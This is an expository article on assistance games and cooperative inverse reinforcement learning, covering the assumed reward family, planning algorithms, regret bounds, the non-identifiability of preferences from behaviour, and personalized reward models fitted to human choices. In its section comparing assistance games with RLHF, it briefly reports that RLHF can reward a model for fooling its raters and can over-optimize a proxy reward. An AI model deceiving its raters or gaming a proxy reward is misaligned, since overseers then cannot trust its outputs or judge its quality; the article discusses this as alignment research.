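# Known reward structure in assistance games, and whether the assumption can scale to general AI training

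## What does an assistance game assume about the human's reward?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task, in which only the person knows what counts as doing it well. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use it to study how a machine could serve wishes that nobody has managed to write down. The idea of a reward function comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The function sets how much reward each outcome earns. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a single reward function, which describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows this function, so the assistant has to infer what it can from her behaviour.

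The best-known version of the model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), introduced by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). In CIRL, the human and the robot both act, and the robot's reward is defined as the human's reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* motivates this design with problems in two other approaches. The first is to have a designer write the reward by hand, which can lead to unintended behaviour. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The second is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot infers the reward function by watching people, usually assuming that their behaviour is the best, or nearly the best, way to earn that reward. The paper identifies two flaws in this method. A robot that watched someone fetch coffee and adopted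 her reward function would end up trying to get coffee for itself. Also, a person who simply makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than she would by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are.

An assistance game removes the need to specify which reward function the human has, but its standard form still requires the designer to specify which reward functions she might have. Whether the approach can scale depends on that requirement.

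### The definition

A CIRL game is a Markov game, meaning it proceeds in steps and the next situation depends only on the current one and the players' actions in it. Eight items specify the game.

- S is the set of world states. Both players see the current state.
- Aᴴ is the set of actions open to the human.
- Aᴿ is the set of actions open to the assistant, which may differ from hers.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the transition rule: the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
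- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One member of it, θ, picks out the human's actual reward function. Only she observes θ, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the parametrised reward function, a rule that turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ before anyone has acted.
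- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward loses in worth for each step of delay.

Play begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far. Only the human's policy can use θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]. This total has no separate term for teaching or learning, but the human still has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, because a better-informed assistant earns more reward for both of them.

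Later work has mostly kept this definition. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), splits the prior into one distribution for the starting state and another for θ, but otherwise changes little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same ingredients, including the prior that both players know. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which treats repeated interactions, represents the human's private preferences as a hidden quantity that the assistant must act without seeing.

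### What the assistant has from the start

Before play begins, the assistant knows every item in the definition, including R, except the value of θ. If it were told θ, it could compute the reward for any actions in any state. The fixed rule R is the reward form, and the set of all functions that R yields as θ ranges over Θ is the reward family. Because the assistant is given the form and has only θ left to learn, the game assumes that the human's true reward function is in that family.

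The definition of an assistance game also assumes that the human has one reward function, knows it exactly, and does not change it during the game. A real person could violate any of these assumptions even if the family of reward functions were right, so they need separate defence.

What the assistant knows about θ at a given moment takes the form of a belief: a probability for each value in Θ. The belief starts out as the prior. Each time the human acts, the assistant revises it by Bayes' rule,

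new belief in θ ∝ P(aᴴ | s, θ) × old belief in θ,

where the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The revised belief is the posterior. The rule moves probability around inside the family and can do nothing else. A reward function outside the family has no probability to begin with, and no amount of multiplication will give it any.

The factor P(aᴴ | s, θ) is the human model, an assumption about how the human's reward leads to her actions. It is not among the eight items because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first consider the ideal case, in which the two players can agree on a pair of policies before the human learns θ. They prove that this case reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. Real users make no such agreement. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that solving an assistance game requires a model that predicts the human's responses, and that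 an assistant with a bad model may serve real people badly.

A common choice is the noisily rational model, in which the human is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the team can expect if she takes it and β measures how rational she is. She chooses almost at random when β is near zero and approaches perfection as β grows. The paper tests this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where θ is the recipe the human has in mind. With four possible recipes and a human who considered what the robot would infer from her actions, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time at β = 5 but 29% of the time at β = 1, when random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The reward family was correct in both cases, since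 the intended dish was always one of the four, but that is evidently not enough if the human's actions reveal little about θ.

Some of this advance knowledge is easier to do without than the rest. An earlier paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), describes a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a person picks a goal from a finite set and an assistant sees her actions but not the goal. The set might hold all the dishes she could want to cook, or all the folders on her computer that she could be trying to reach. CIRL treats the human as a player who can adapt to the assistant, but this model treats her as a fixed part of the environment, so it has no room for deliberate teaching. The assistant estimates from experience how she behaves and how often she pursues each goal, which correspond to the human model and the prior that CIRL takes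 as given. But it must have the set of possible goals from the start.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a small problem about office supplies. The human and the robot can make paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much she prefers the former. If a player makes p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

R = θp + (1 − θ)q.

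The human values only paperclips at θ = 1, only staples at θ = 0, and both equally at θ = ½. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human goes first and makes two items by hand, choosing (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The robot sees what she made and then chooses once between making (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0).

Suppose, as in the paper's illustration, the robot knows that she makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, one of each if θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips otherwise. If it sees her make two staples, it can rule out values of θ from ⅓ upwards. The values below ⅓ remain equally likely, so the posterior is uniform between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙.

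The robot has no further chance to learn, and the reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward of each action is the reward it would have if θ were exactly ⅙. The expected reward is ⅚ × 90 = 75 for ninety staples, 50 for fifty of each (whatever θ is), and ⅙ × 90 = 15 for ninety paperclips, so the robot makes ninety staples. The same arithmetic covers the other two cases.

| The human makes | Posterior for θ | Mean | Value of (0, 90) | Value of (50, 50) | Value of (90, 0) |
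|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | uniform, 0 to ⅓ | ⅙ | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| (1, 1) | uniform, ⅓ to ⅔ | ½ | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| (2, 0) | uniform, ⅔ to 1 | ⅚ | 15 | 50 | 75 |

Without any observation, the mean of θ would be ½ and the robot would make fifty of each, for a value of 50. The three possible observations are equally likely, so watching one action raises the expected value to about 67. After seeing two staples, the robot still doesn't know θ exactly, but its choice to make ninety staples is right because that is better than fifty of each for every θ below 4/9. After seeing one of each, it may choose wrongly. If θ = 0.35, for example, ninety staples would be worth 58.5 to her, while the mixed batch is worth 50.

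The example also shows how much the robot's interpretation of an action depends on its model of the human. If she simply maximised the reward from her own two items, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly ½. But if θ = 0.49, and the robot responds to two staples with ninety staples and to a mixed pair with fifty of each, then by making one of each she gives up 0.02 of reward on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell calculates that her best rule is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So the same pair of objects can mean that θ is exactly ½, within about 0.05 of ½, or, under the illustrative rule, anywhere in the middle third.

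In this example, the robot is given the form of the human's reward before she acts. She values only paperclips and staples, and she would trade one for the other at a constant rate, so the ninetieth staple is worth as much to her as the first. The robot has to infer only one number, θ, from her action. No value of θ between 0 and 1 can represent a dislike of wasted wire, or a wish for no more than a boxful of either.

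### Features and linear rewards

The office-supplies reward is a simple case of the form that dominates this literature. A feature is a measured property of a state or an action: the number of staples, say, or a robot arm's distance from a vase. A feature function φ turns each state s into a list of such measurements, and the reward is their weighted sum,

R = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

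Here θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. A large positive weight means the human wants more of the property, and a negative weight means she wants less. The assistant knows φ and has to learn the weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this form in their experiment, a simulated navigation task on a grid. The human steered the robot for the first half of the time, then the robot started from a random position and moved by itself. Each feature measured closeness to one of three or ten points on the map. The locations of these points were common knowledge, so the robot knew from the start which places could matter and had to learn only how much each one did, and whether it was good or bad. The experiment compared steering straight for the highest reward with steering along a path meant to teach the robot. They measured regret, or how far the robot's reward fell short of what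 it would have earned had it known θ. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, teaching cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten.

That is good evidence that a person who teaches is easier to assist, and that ten weights are harder to convey than three. But it isn't evidence that the assumed form of the reward is right, because the experimenters tested 500 values of θ and each defined a reward in the same features the robot used, so the true reward could not lie outside the assumed family.

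Ten years later the practice is much the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a linear reward over state features, notes that the choice of features is critical to what rewards a robot can learn, and assumes that a candidate set is available. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes the same assumption, but notes that the candidates no longer have to come from an engineer, because a program can learn them from data or a large language model can propose them from a description of the task. Either source makes the list easier to write, but the robot still receives it before it begins to learn the weights.

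A linear reward is hardly restrictive by itself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which assumes a known feature function for a two-player game, notes that any reward fits the linear form if each pair of actions has its own feature, weighted by the reward for that pair. With twenty actions for each player, this takes 400 weights. The restriction comes from using fewer features, which lets the assistant carry what it learns in one situation over to another because the same weights apply in both. With one feature per pair, the assistant can't use evidence about one pair to learn about another unless the prior links them.

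The parameters need not be weights. In ChefWorld they are recipes, and Laidlaw and colleagues allow θ to be any information that encodes the task, such as a set of tests that a finished piece of software should pass. The formal definition is so permissive that the objection "human values are not a weighted sum" does not apply to the general model, though it may well apply to many of the systems built on it. But however general θ is, R can depend only on what the state, the actions and θ record. If the description of the office records only paperclips, staples and the round number, no choice of Θ will produce a reward that depends on noise.

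### How this differs from training on human feedback

Developers usually fit general-purpose AI models to people's preferences with a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgements, typically about which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score the answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

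In RLHF, the human judges finished answers from outside the task, and her judgements become data. In an assistance game, she acts in the same environment as the assistant, and everything she does there is evidence about θ. RLHF trains the policy against a single reward model as if that were the objective, although Lambert calls it a proxy at best and warns that training can over-optimize it. An assistant in an assistance game keeps a distribution over θ while it works, so it can benefit from asking a question, or from waiting and watching.

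Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF can reward a model for fooling the people who rate its answers, whereas the assistant in an assistance game is scored on the true reward, so fooling the human doesn't raise its score. The argument is sound within the model. But the "true" reward used in training is one that the designers drew from their own prior, so a real user is protected only to the extent that her preferences resemble something in that prior. RLHF assumes less in this one respect. Nobody has to list the features beforehand, because the reward model, normally a neural network, learns whatever patterns in the answers help it predict the raters' judgements.

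Whether assistance games could replace some uses of RLHF therefore depends on three questions about the form of the reward. Do people's preferences, across the tasks they would give a general assistant, fit a family of reward functions that someone can specify in advance? If they don't, how much harm does the error do, and does the assistant still accept correction? Can an assistant learn the form instead of starting with it?

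## Why fix the form of the reward in advance?

An assistant that knows the form of the reward can plan before it has learned anything, because it can predict how a person with the preferences given by each value of θ would act. The form matters most directly for this planning. The best recent performance guarantees depend on it less than one might expect, and knowing the form is not enough to learn from a few demonstrations.

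### Planning for every possible preference

Assistance games are hard to plan for because the two players know different things. They are a special case of the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several players share a reward but each sees only part of the situation. General algorithms for Dec-POMDPs take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

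Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them an instruction at every step. The coordinator tells the assistant which action to take, but because it doesn't know θ, it has to give the human a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich, take tomatoes if you want soup." The coordinator is a single agent acting on a belief about something it cannot see, so its problem is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Since θ is the only private information and never changes, this POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player has observed. This reduction to a POMDP implies that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and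 the assistant's belief about θ.

The coordinator has far more instructions to choose from than states to track. A rule for the human assigns one of her |Aᴴ| actions to each value of θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules. At every step, the coordinator picks a rule and one of the assistant's |Aᴿ| actions, which gives it |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| choices. In the office-supplies game, each player has three actions. If θ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, there are 101 times as many hidden states as world states, which is manageable, but the coordinator has 3¹⁰² choices at every step, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸.

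Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential factor. POMDP algorithms typically work backwards from the end of the task, building conditional plans for the assistant. Each plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and, for every action aᴴ the human might take, a further plan v(aᴴ) to follow afterwards. A person who knows θ and the assistant's plan can work out which of her own actions leads to the best result. The algorithm can do the same calculation for her, once for each θ, so it never has to list her rules. The value of a plan becomes

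V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_{aᴴ} Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ).

This is a Bellman update, a step that computes what a plan is worth now from what its continuations are worth one step later. The new part is the maximum over aᴴ, which keeps only the human's best response. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step needs less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. To allow for a noisily rational human, they can replace the maximum with an average weighted by the probability of each action. Either way, the algorithm must know the form of the reward, because it predicts the human's action by evaluating R at every θ.

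The update was tested on a cooking game in which each recipe is one value of θ. With two ingredients, each player has three actions: add either ingredient, or do nothing.

| Recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

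The number of ingredients mattered more than the number of recipes. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified update took five seconds. But the modified update still stores a value for every combination of s and θ, and Θ can be enormous. Ten weights with ten possible levels each give ten billion values of θ. Exact planning is therefore better suited to a short list of possibilities, and planning with very many goals requires approximation.

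A solution to the whole game can also contain signals that would make no sense outside it. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but adding bread or meat might have confused the robot, since both dishes use them. An idle turn can mean "sandwich" only because both players know that these are the only two options. Across the simulations with three ingredients, pairs that solved the game always made the right dish, while pairs whose human acted as if she were alone failed up to half the time.

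### Guarantees over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a game repeated over T rounds. In each round the human has one of N possible preferences and takes one of M_H actions. The assistant sees her action and then takes one of M_A actions, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference may change between rounds, but only on a schedule fixed before play begins. The paper measures regret against 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round from that target shrinks to zero.

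The paper gives learning algorithms for both players whose regret is at most of the order of

M_H^(5/4) M_A^(3/4) T^(3/4) log(M_A T) + M_A M_H √T.

If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates strings of human actions into assistant policies, the dependence on T improves to √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. Neither bound depends on N, which affects only the running time. The running time is polynomial in N, M_H, M_A and T.

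N drops out because the assistant's policy is a list with one reply for each human action. Once the list is fixed, the human picks whichever entry suits her current preference, so the pair only have to learn M_H entries, however many preferences there are. The benchmark is also limited to one reply per human action. With a thousand preferences and three human actions, even the best pair can produce only three different replies. Low regret then means the players use her three signals well, but she may still be far from getting what she wants.

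The 63% is also a limit. The paper shows that an algorithm that achieved a higher fraction in polynomial time per round could solve the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible, which computer scientists believe is intractable. In the game, the elements are preferences, and each set contains the preferences that one of the assistant's replies would satisfy.

The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on the players' earlier actions. The proof uses a game in which the human has N possible preferences but only N − 1 signals, and the assistant must name her current preference. In hindsight, a fixed code that leaves out the rarest preference succeeds in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. During play, however, the two players choose their policies separately, and in every round there is at least one preference that the assistant has at most an even chance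 of naming correctly. An adversary who has seen the earlier rounds can select that preference each time. The players then lose at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round compared with the best pair, which is a sixth when N = 3 and approaches a half as N grows. This game also produces a permanent shortfall against the 63% target, but only if the human has at least four signals.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every way a person's preferences might react to an assistant, including the case of an adversary who chooses whatever the assistant is least likely to understand. A person whose tastes shift because of the assistant's recommendations is not such an adversary, and the theorem leaves open whether an assistant could handle some milder kind of reaction.

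It's less clear that these guarantees are a reason to fix the reward form. In the version without a shared code, the assistant needs only its own actions and the reward from each round. Only the human's algorithm evaluates the reward function. In CIRL, by contrast, the assistant's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it never observes the reward directly. A reliable score after every round makes up for not knowing the form, but the unwritten wishes that assistance games are meant to serve don't come with a score.

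### What one demonstration can teach

The trick of giving each pair of actions its own feature, which makes any reward linear, extends to any finite set of states. Each state-action pair (s′, a′), where a′ stands for both players' actions, gets a feature equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else:

R(s, a) = Σ θ_{s′,a′} · 1[s = s′ and a = a′] = θ_{s,a},

with one parameter for each pair. This is the universal reward family. It can't be misspecified, as long as the states record everything the human cares about, but for the same reason it rules nothing out. To say that the reward is "parametrised" is therefore to say nothing until the family is small or the prior favours some of its members over others.

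A small example shows what goes wrong. A woman is storing boxes while a robot watches. Downstairs she can use a high shelf, A, or the floor, B. The robot will later work alone upstairs, where it can use a high shelf, C, or the floor, D. Each place is worth either 0 or 1 to her. Under the robot's prior, the four values are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 16 possible reward functions are equally likely. She picks the better place, or picks at random if both are worth the same, and the robot's model of her includes this rule.

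She puts a box on shelf A, which rules out the case where only B is good. The case where only A is good now has probability ½, and the cases where both are good or neither is have ¼ each. The chance that A is worth 1 has risen from ½ to ¾. The chance that B is worth 1 has fallen from ½ to ¼, because passing over an available option is evidence about it. Her action was equally likely whatever C and D were worth, so each still has a probability of ½. That would be true even if she stored a thousand boxes downstairs, so the robot can only guess what the upstairs shelves are worth.

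Now suppose the designer says that only height matters, so C must be worth the same as A, and D the same as B. That leaves four of the 16 possible reward functions. After the same demonstration, C has an expected value of ¾ and D of ¼. The robot chooses C, and its expected reward is as high as if it knew her preferences exactly, because C is either better than D or worth the same.

An informative prior can have the same effect without shrinking the family. The designer can keep all 16 functions, give probability c to the hypothesis that only height matters, which links the two floors, and otherwise treat the four values as independent. After the demonstration, the expected value of C is ½ + c/4, which is ½ with no link, ⅝ when c is ½, and ¾ when the link is certain. The demonstration doesn't change c, because she was equally likely to use shelf A whether or not the link holds, so the robot's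 beliefs about how downstairs relates to upstairs come entirely from the designer.

A small family of reward functions doesn't make every demonstration informative, either. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid-navigation experiment, a human who went straight to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot little besides where that spot was. The robot learned best when it expected her behaviour to be somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfection, too many values of θ predicted the same path.

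In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) avoid assuming a small family of rewards. They treat the reward as a separate unknown number for every state and rely on the assistant's power to change the human's surroundings. They prove that for any reward function there is an environment in which the human's best policy reveals that function completely, apart from its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what she should do. Using this result requires that the assistant can create any environment, that the human responds perfectly, and that the assistant sees what she would do in every state. Even then, the right environment depends on the reward the assistant is trying to find, so the assistant can use the theorem to check a guess in one episode, but not to come up with the guess.

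The experiments used less favorable conditions. In a simulated maze with 392 states, the assistant unlocked two doors at a time while the human steered a cart towards rewards whose locations only she knew. Watching her in a series of different mazes gave the assistant a better estimate of the reward than watching her repeatedly in the same one. So a designer can learn about the reward by controlling the environment instead of assuming that the reward belongs to a small family, but still has to assume something about how the human chooses.

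### Preferences and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann consider what happens without that last assumption. They separate a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. In assistance games, the planner is called the human model, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover both R and p.

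A person's behaviour does not uniquely determine their reward function. Suppose the woman with the boxes always uses high shelves. She may prefer high shelves and choose well, or prefer the floor and reliably choose the worse option. She may also use high shelves out of habit, whatever she wants, which is compatible with any reward function. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. A reviewer's summary published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, describes the most worrying case, a planner that fits the behaviour while pursuing the exact opposite of the true reward. An assistant that settled on the wrong explanation could do almost as badly as possible, according to a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

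Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the true one. The explanation that a person is rational and likes high shelves differs by little more than two minus signs from the explanation that she is perverse and dislikes them. The habit explanation needs only a record of what she does. An accurate account of a real person's wants and biases may well be longer than either.

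More data of the same kind doesn't help. If two explanations assign the same probability to everything she does, Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same factor, so

P(p₁, R₁ | data) / P(p₂, R₂ | data) = P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂).

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. Choosing between the theories makes no practical difference, because either can be used to predict, but with preferences the choice matters because an assistant would act in opposite ways depending on which explanation it used.

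In the box example, a designer might assume that only height matters but allow a probability q that the woman always chooses the worse place. After she uses shelf A once, the expected value of C is ¾ − q/2. This is 0.75 if the robot is sure she chooses well, 0.70 if q is 0.1, and 0.5, no better than a guess, if q is ½. After many boxes on shelf A, the expected value of C approaches 1 − q. The robot's estimate of q never changes, because the prior treats the two places alike and a woman who chooses badly is as likely as one who chooses well to produce any given sequence of choices.

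So the designer doesn't have to be certain that people choose well, only to think it more likely than the reverse, which seems a safe assumption. But any doubt about this at the start will remain at the end. The theorem shows that some of what the assistant concludes must come from its model of the human, however much behaviour it sees. This is not an objection to learning rewards from behaviour under a stated human model.

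An assistant can even learn something about a person's mistakes, within limits. In one set of experiments, Kleine Büning and colleagues had the assistant infer both the reward and how rational the human was, and its estimate of the reward improved as it watched her in more mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann find that extra environments don't help. The two results are compatible because the maze assistant considered only people somewhere between random and perfectly rational, which excluded perverse people from the start.

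However, a human model is not enough by itself to identify the reward. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information, saying that the reward and planner together contain more information than the policy. The paper then claims that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. That claim is too strong without some qualification. If every outcome is worth the same to a perfectly rational person, anything she does is optimal, so a constant reward is always a possible explanation of her behavior. The designer also has to exclude such rewards or treat them as unlikely.

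Restricting the rewards can help to identify the planner. In the office-supplies game, a woman who makes two staples could be a sensible person who values staples or a perverse one who values paperclips. Every reward in the family makes some supplies better than none. So if she could also make nothing, and only the reward from her own turn counted, a sensible person would always make something and a perverse one would make nothing. Making two staples would then show that she is sensible. The robot can tell because the designer has assumed that nobody minds having more office supplies. If she does mind, and sensibly makes nothing, the robot will conclude that she is perverse, learn nothing about θ, and make her fifty paperclips and fifty staples.

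## Can a manageable set of parameters describe what people want across real tasks?

Anyone who chooses a fixed reward family for real tasks takes the same risk as the designer of the office-supplies robot, but on a larger scale. The usual family is weighted sums of features, and decision theorists worked out decades ago which preferences it can represent.

### When preferences add up

The standard account is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa on choices that involve several goals at once. They call each thing a person cares about an attribute. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if her ranking of options that differ only within the group stays the same at every level of the other attributes. Suppose every group passes this test, at least three attributes matter to her, and a few technical conditions such as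 continuity hold. Then some sum of separate scores, one for each attribute, ranks all outcomes as she does:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₖ(xₖ).

In an assistance game, each score would be a weighted feature. The scores can be curved, so their sum can represent someone who wants more staples but values each extra one less.

Ordinary preferences about dinner can violate the condition. Suppose a man prefers red wine to white with steak, but white to red with fish. If his score for a meal were a score for the wine plus a score for the food, his choice with steak would imply that red scores higher than white, and his choice with fish would imply the opposite. No weights fit both choices, even though his preferences are rational.

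An assistant needs a stronger condition, additive independence, because it doesn't know θ or exactly what will happen and so has to compare expected rewards. Under this condition, a person cares how likely each level of each attribute is, but not which levels occur together. Suppose a traveller likes sun and comfortable hotels. One trip has an even chance of sun with a comfortable hotel or rain with a shabby one. Another has an even chance of sun with a shabby hotel or rain with a comfortable one. Both trips offer a 50% chance of sun and a 50% chance of comfort, so any weighted sum of the two attributes gives both trips the same expected reward. But she spends wet days indoors and prefers the second trip, because it never leaves her in a shabby hotel in the rain.

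One extra term can represent her. Let a be 1 if the weather is sunny and b be 1 if the hotel is comfortable, with both 0 otherwise, and suppose that

U = 0.7a + 0.5b − 0.2ab.

The first trip is then worth 0.5 and the second 0.6. Keeney and Raiffa show that a single extra constant covers all the interactions, even with many attributes, if her attitude to gambles on any group of attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The wine drinker's preferences don't meet this condition either, since the food reverses his ranking of the wines. Without such a condition, the number of parameters grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes need ten weights in a plain sum, 55 if every pair can interact, and 1,023 if every combination can, which brings the designer back to the universal family.

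Assistance games also add up rewards over time, so the value of today's lunch can't depend on yesterday's unless the state records what yesterday's lunch was. The designer has to anticipate such dependencies to include them in the state.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people about separate features as well as whole objects, but acknowledges that some preferences may not break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the bounciness, colour or size of balls in general. A feature for "is a football" would reproduce that choice, but it wouldn't help predict how the person feels about a tennis ball.

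Much of the recent evidence on how often people's preferences meet these conditions comes from choices between answers written by language models.

### Components shared across people

In 2025, several research groups proposed nearly the same model of individual preferences. If x is a prompt and y an answer, person h gives the answer the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

This is the linear reward of an assistance game, except that nobody writes the features. A neural network learns φ from many people's choices between pairs of answers, and everyone shares the result. For a new person, the system keeps φ fixed and estimates only her weights w_h from a few of her choices. It assumes that she picks answer y₁ over y₂ with probability

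1 / (1 + exp(−w_h · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)])),

which is a noisily rational human model for two options. If a few weights predict the choices of people the network has never met, that is some evidence that a manageable reward family exists.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method can find such features when they do exist. They programmed 13 features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and defined each simulated rater by whether it liked or disliked each one, which allows 8,192 different raters. These raters judged answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training examples. The network received the raters' choices but not the 13 features. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their other choices about 70% of the time. The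 large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten examples in the prompt.

Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices, then refitted its last layer for each new rater. This did no better than leaving the layer unchanged. Apparently, a network can learn features on which raters differ only if the training data records which choices came from the same rater. But the simulated raters were designed to follow a weighted sum, so the experiment cannot show that people do. Even the tests meant to resemble real users used other reward models in place of people.

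Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, came closer to real preferences. One of their datasets has 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers. The other builds on PRISM, a collection of conversations that about 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The method needs several people's opinions of the same answers, which PRISM lacks, so a language model simulated the participants' missing judgements. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method beat a single shared reward model by 10–15% on ROC AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones. On PRISM, using more than six components improved the results little.

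Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first chose the answer they preferred from each of 15 pairs, and the system used these choices to estimate their weights. They then did the same for 15 more pairs, each containing an answer from GPT-4o and a version adjusted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the features came entirely from simulated users. However, the adjusted answers were compared only with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers adjusted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

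Two other papers report accuracy on real people's choices. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model that turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and learns how to combine those numbers into a few components. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person by a probability distribution instead of a single list of weights, so that a person who has made few or inconsistent choices gets a less confident estimate. Both papers used PRISM, TL;DR (judgements of Reddit post summaries) and PersonalLLM (whose users are simulated).

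| Paper | Data | New people | Components | Accuracy on new people | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 643 | chosen from 2–50 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 623 | 12 | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Bose and colleagues | TL;DR | 20 | chosen from 2–50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | TL;DR | 20 | 8 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 1,000 simulated | chosen from 2–50 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
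| Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 1,000 simulated | 8 | 95.1% | 90.5% |

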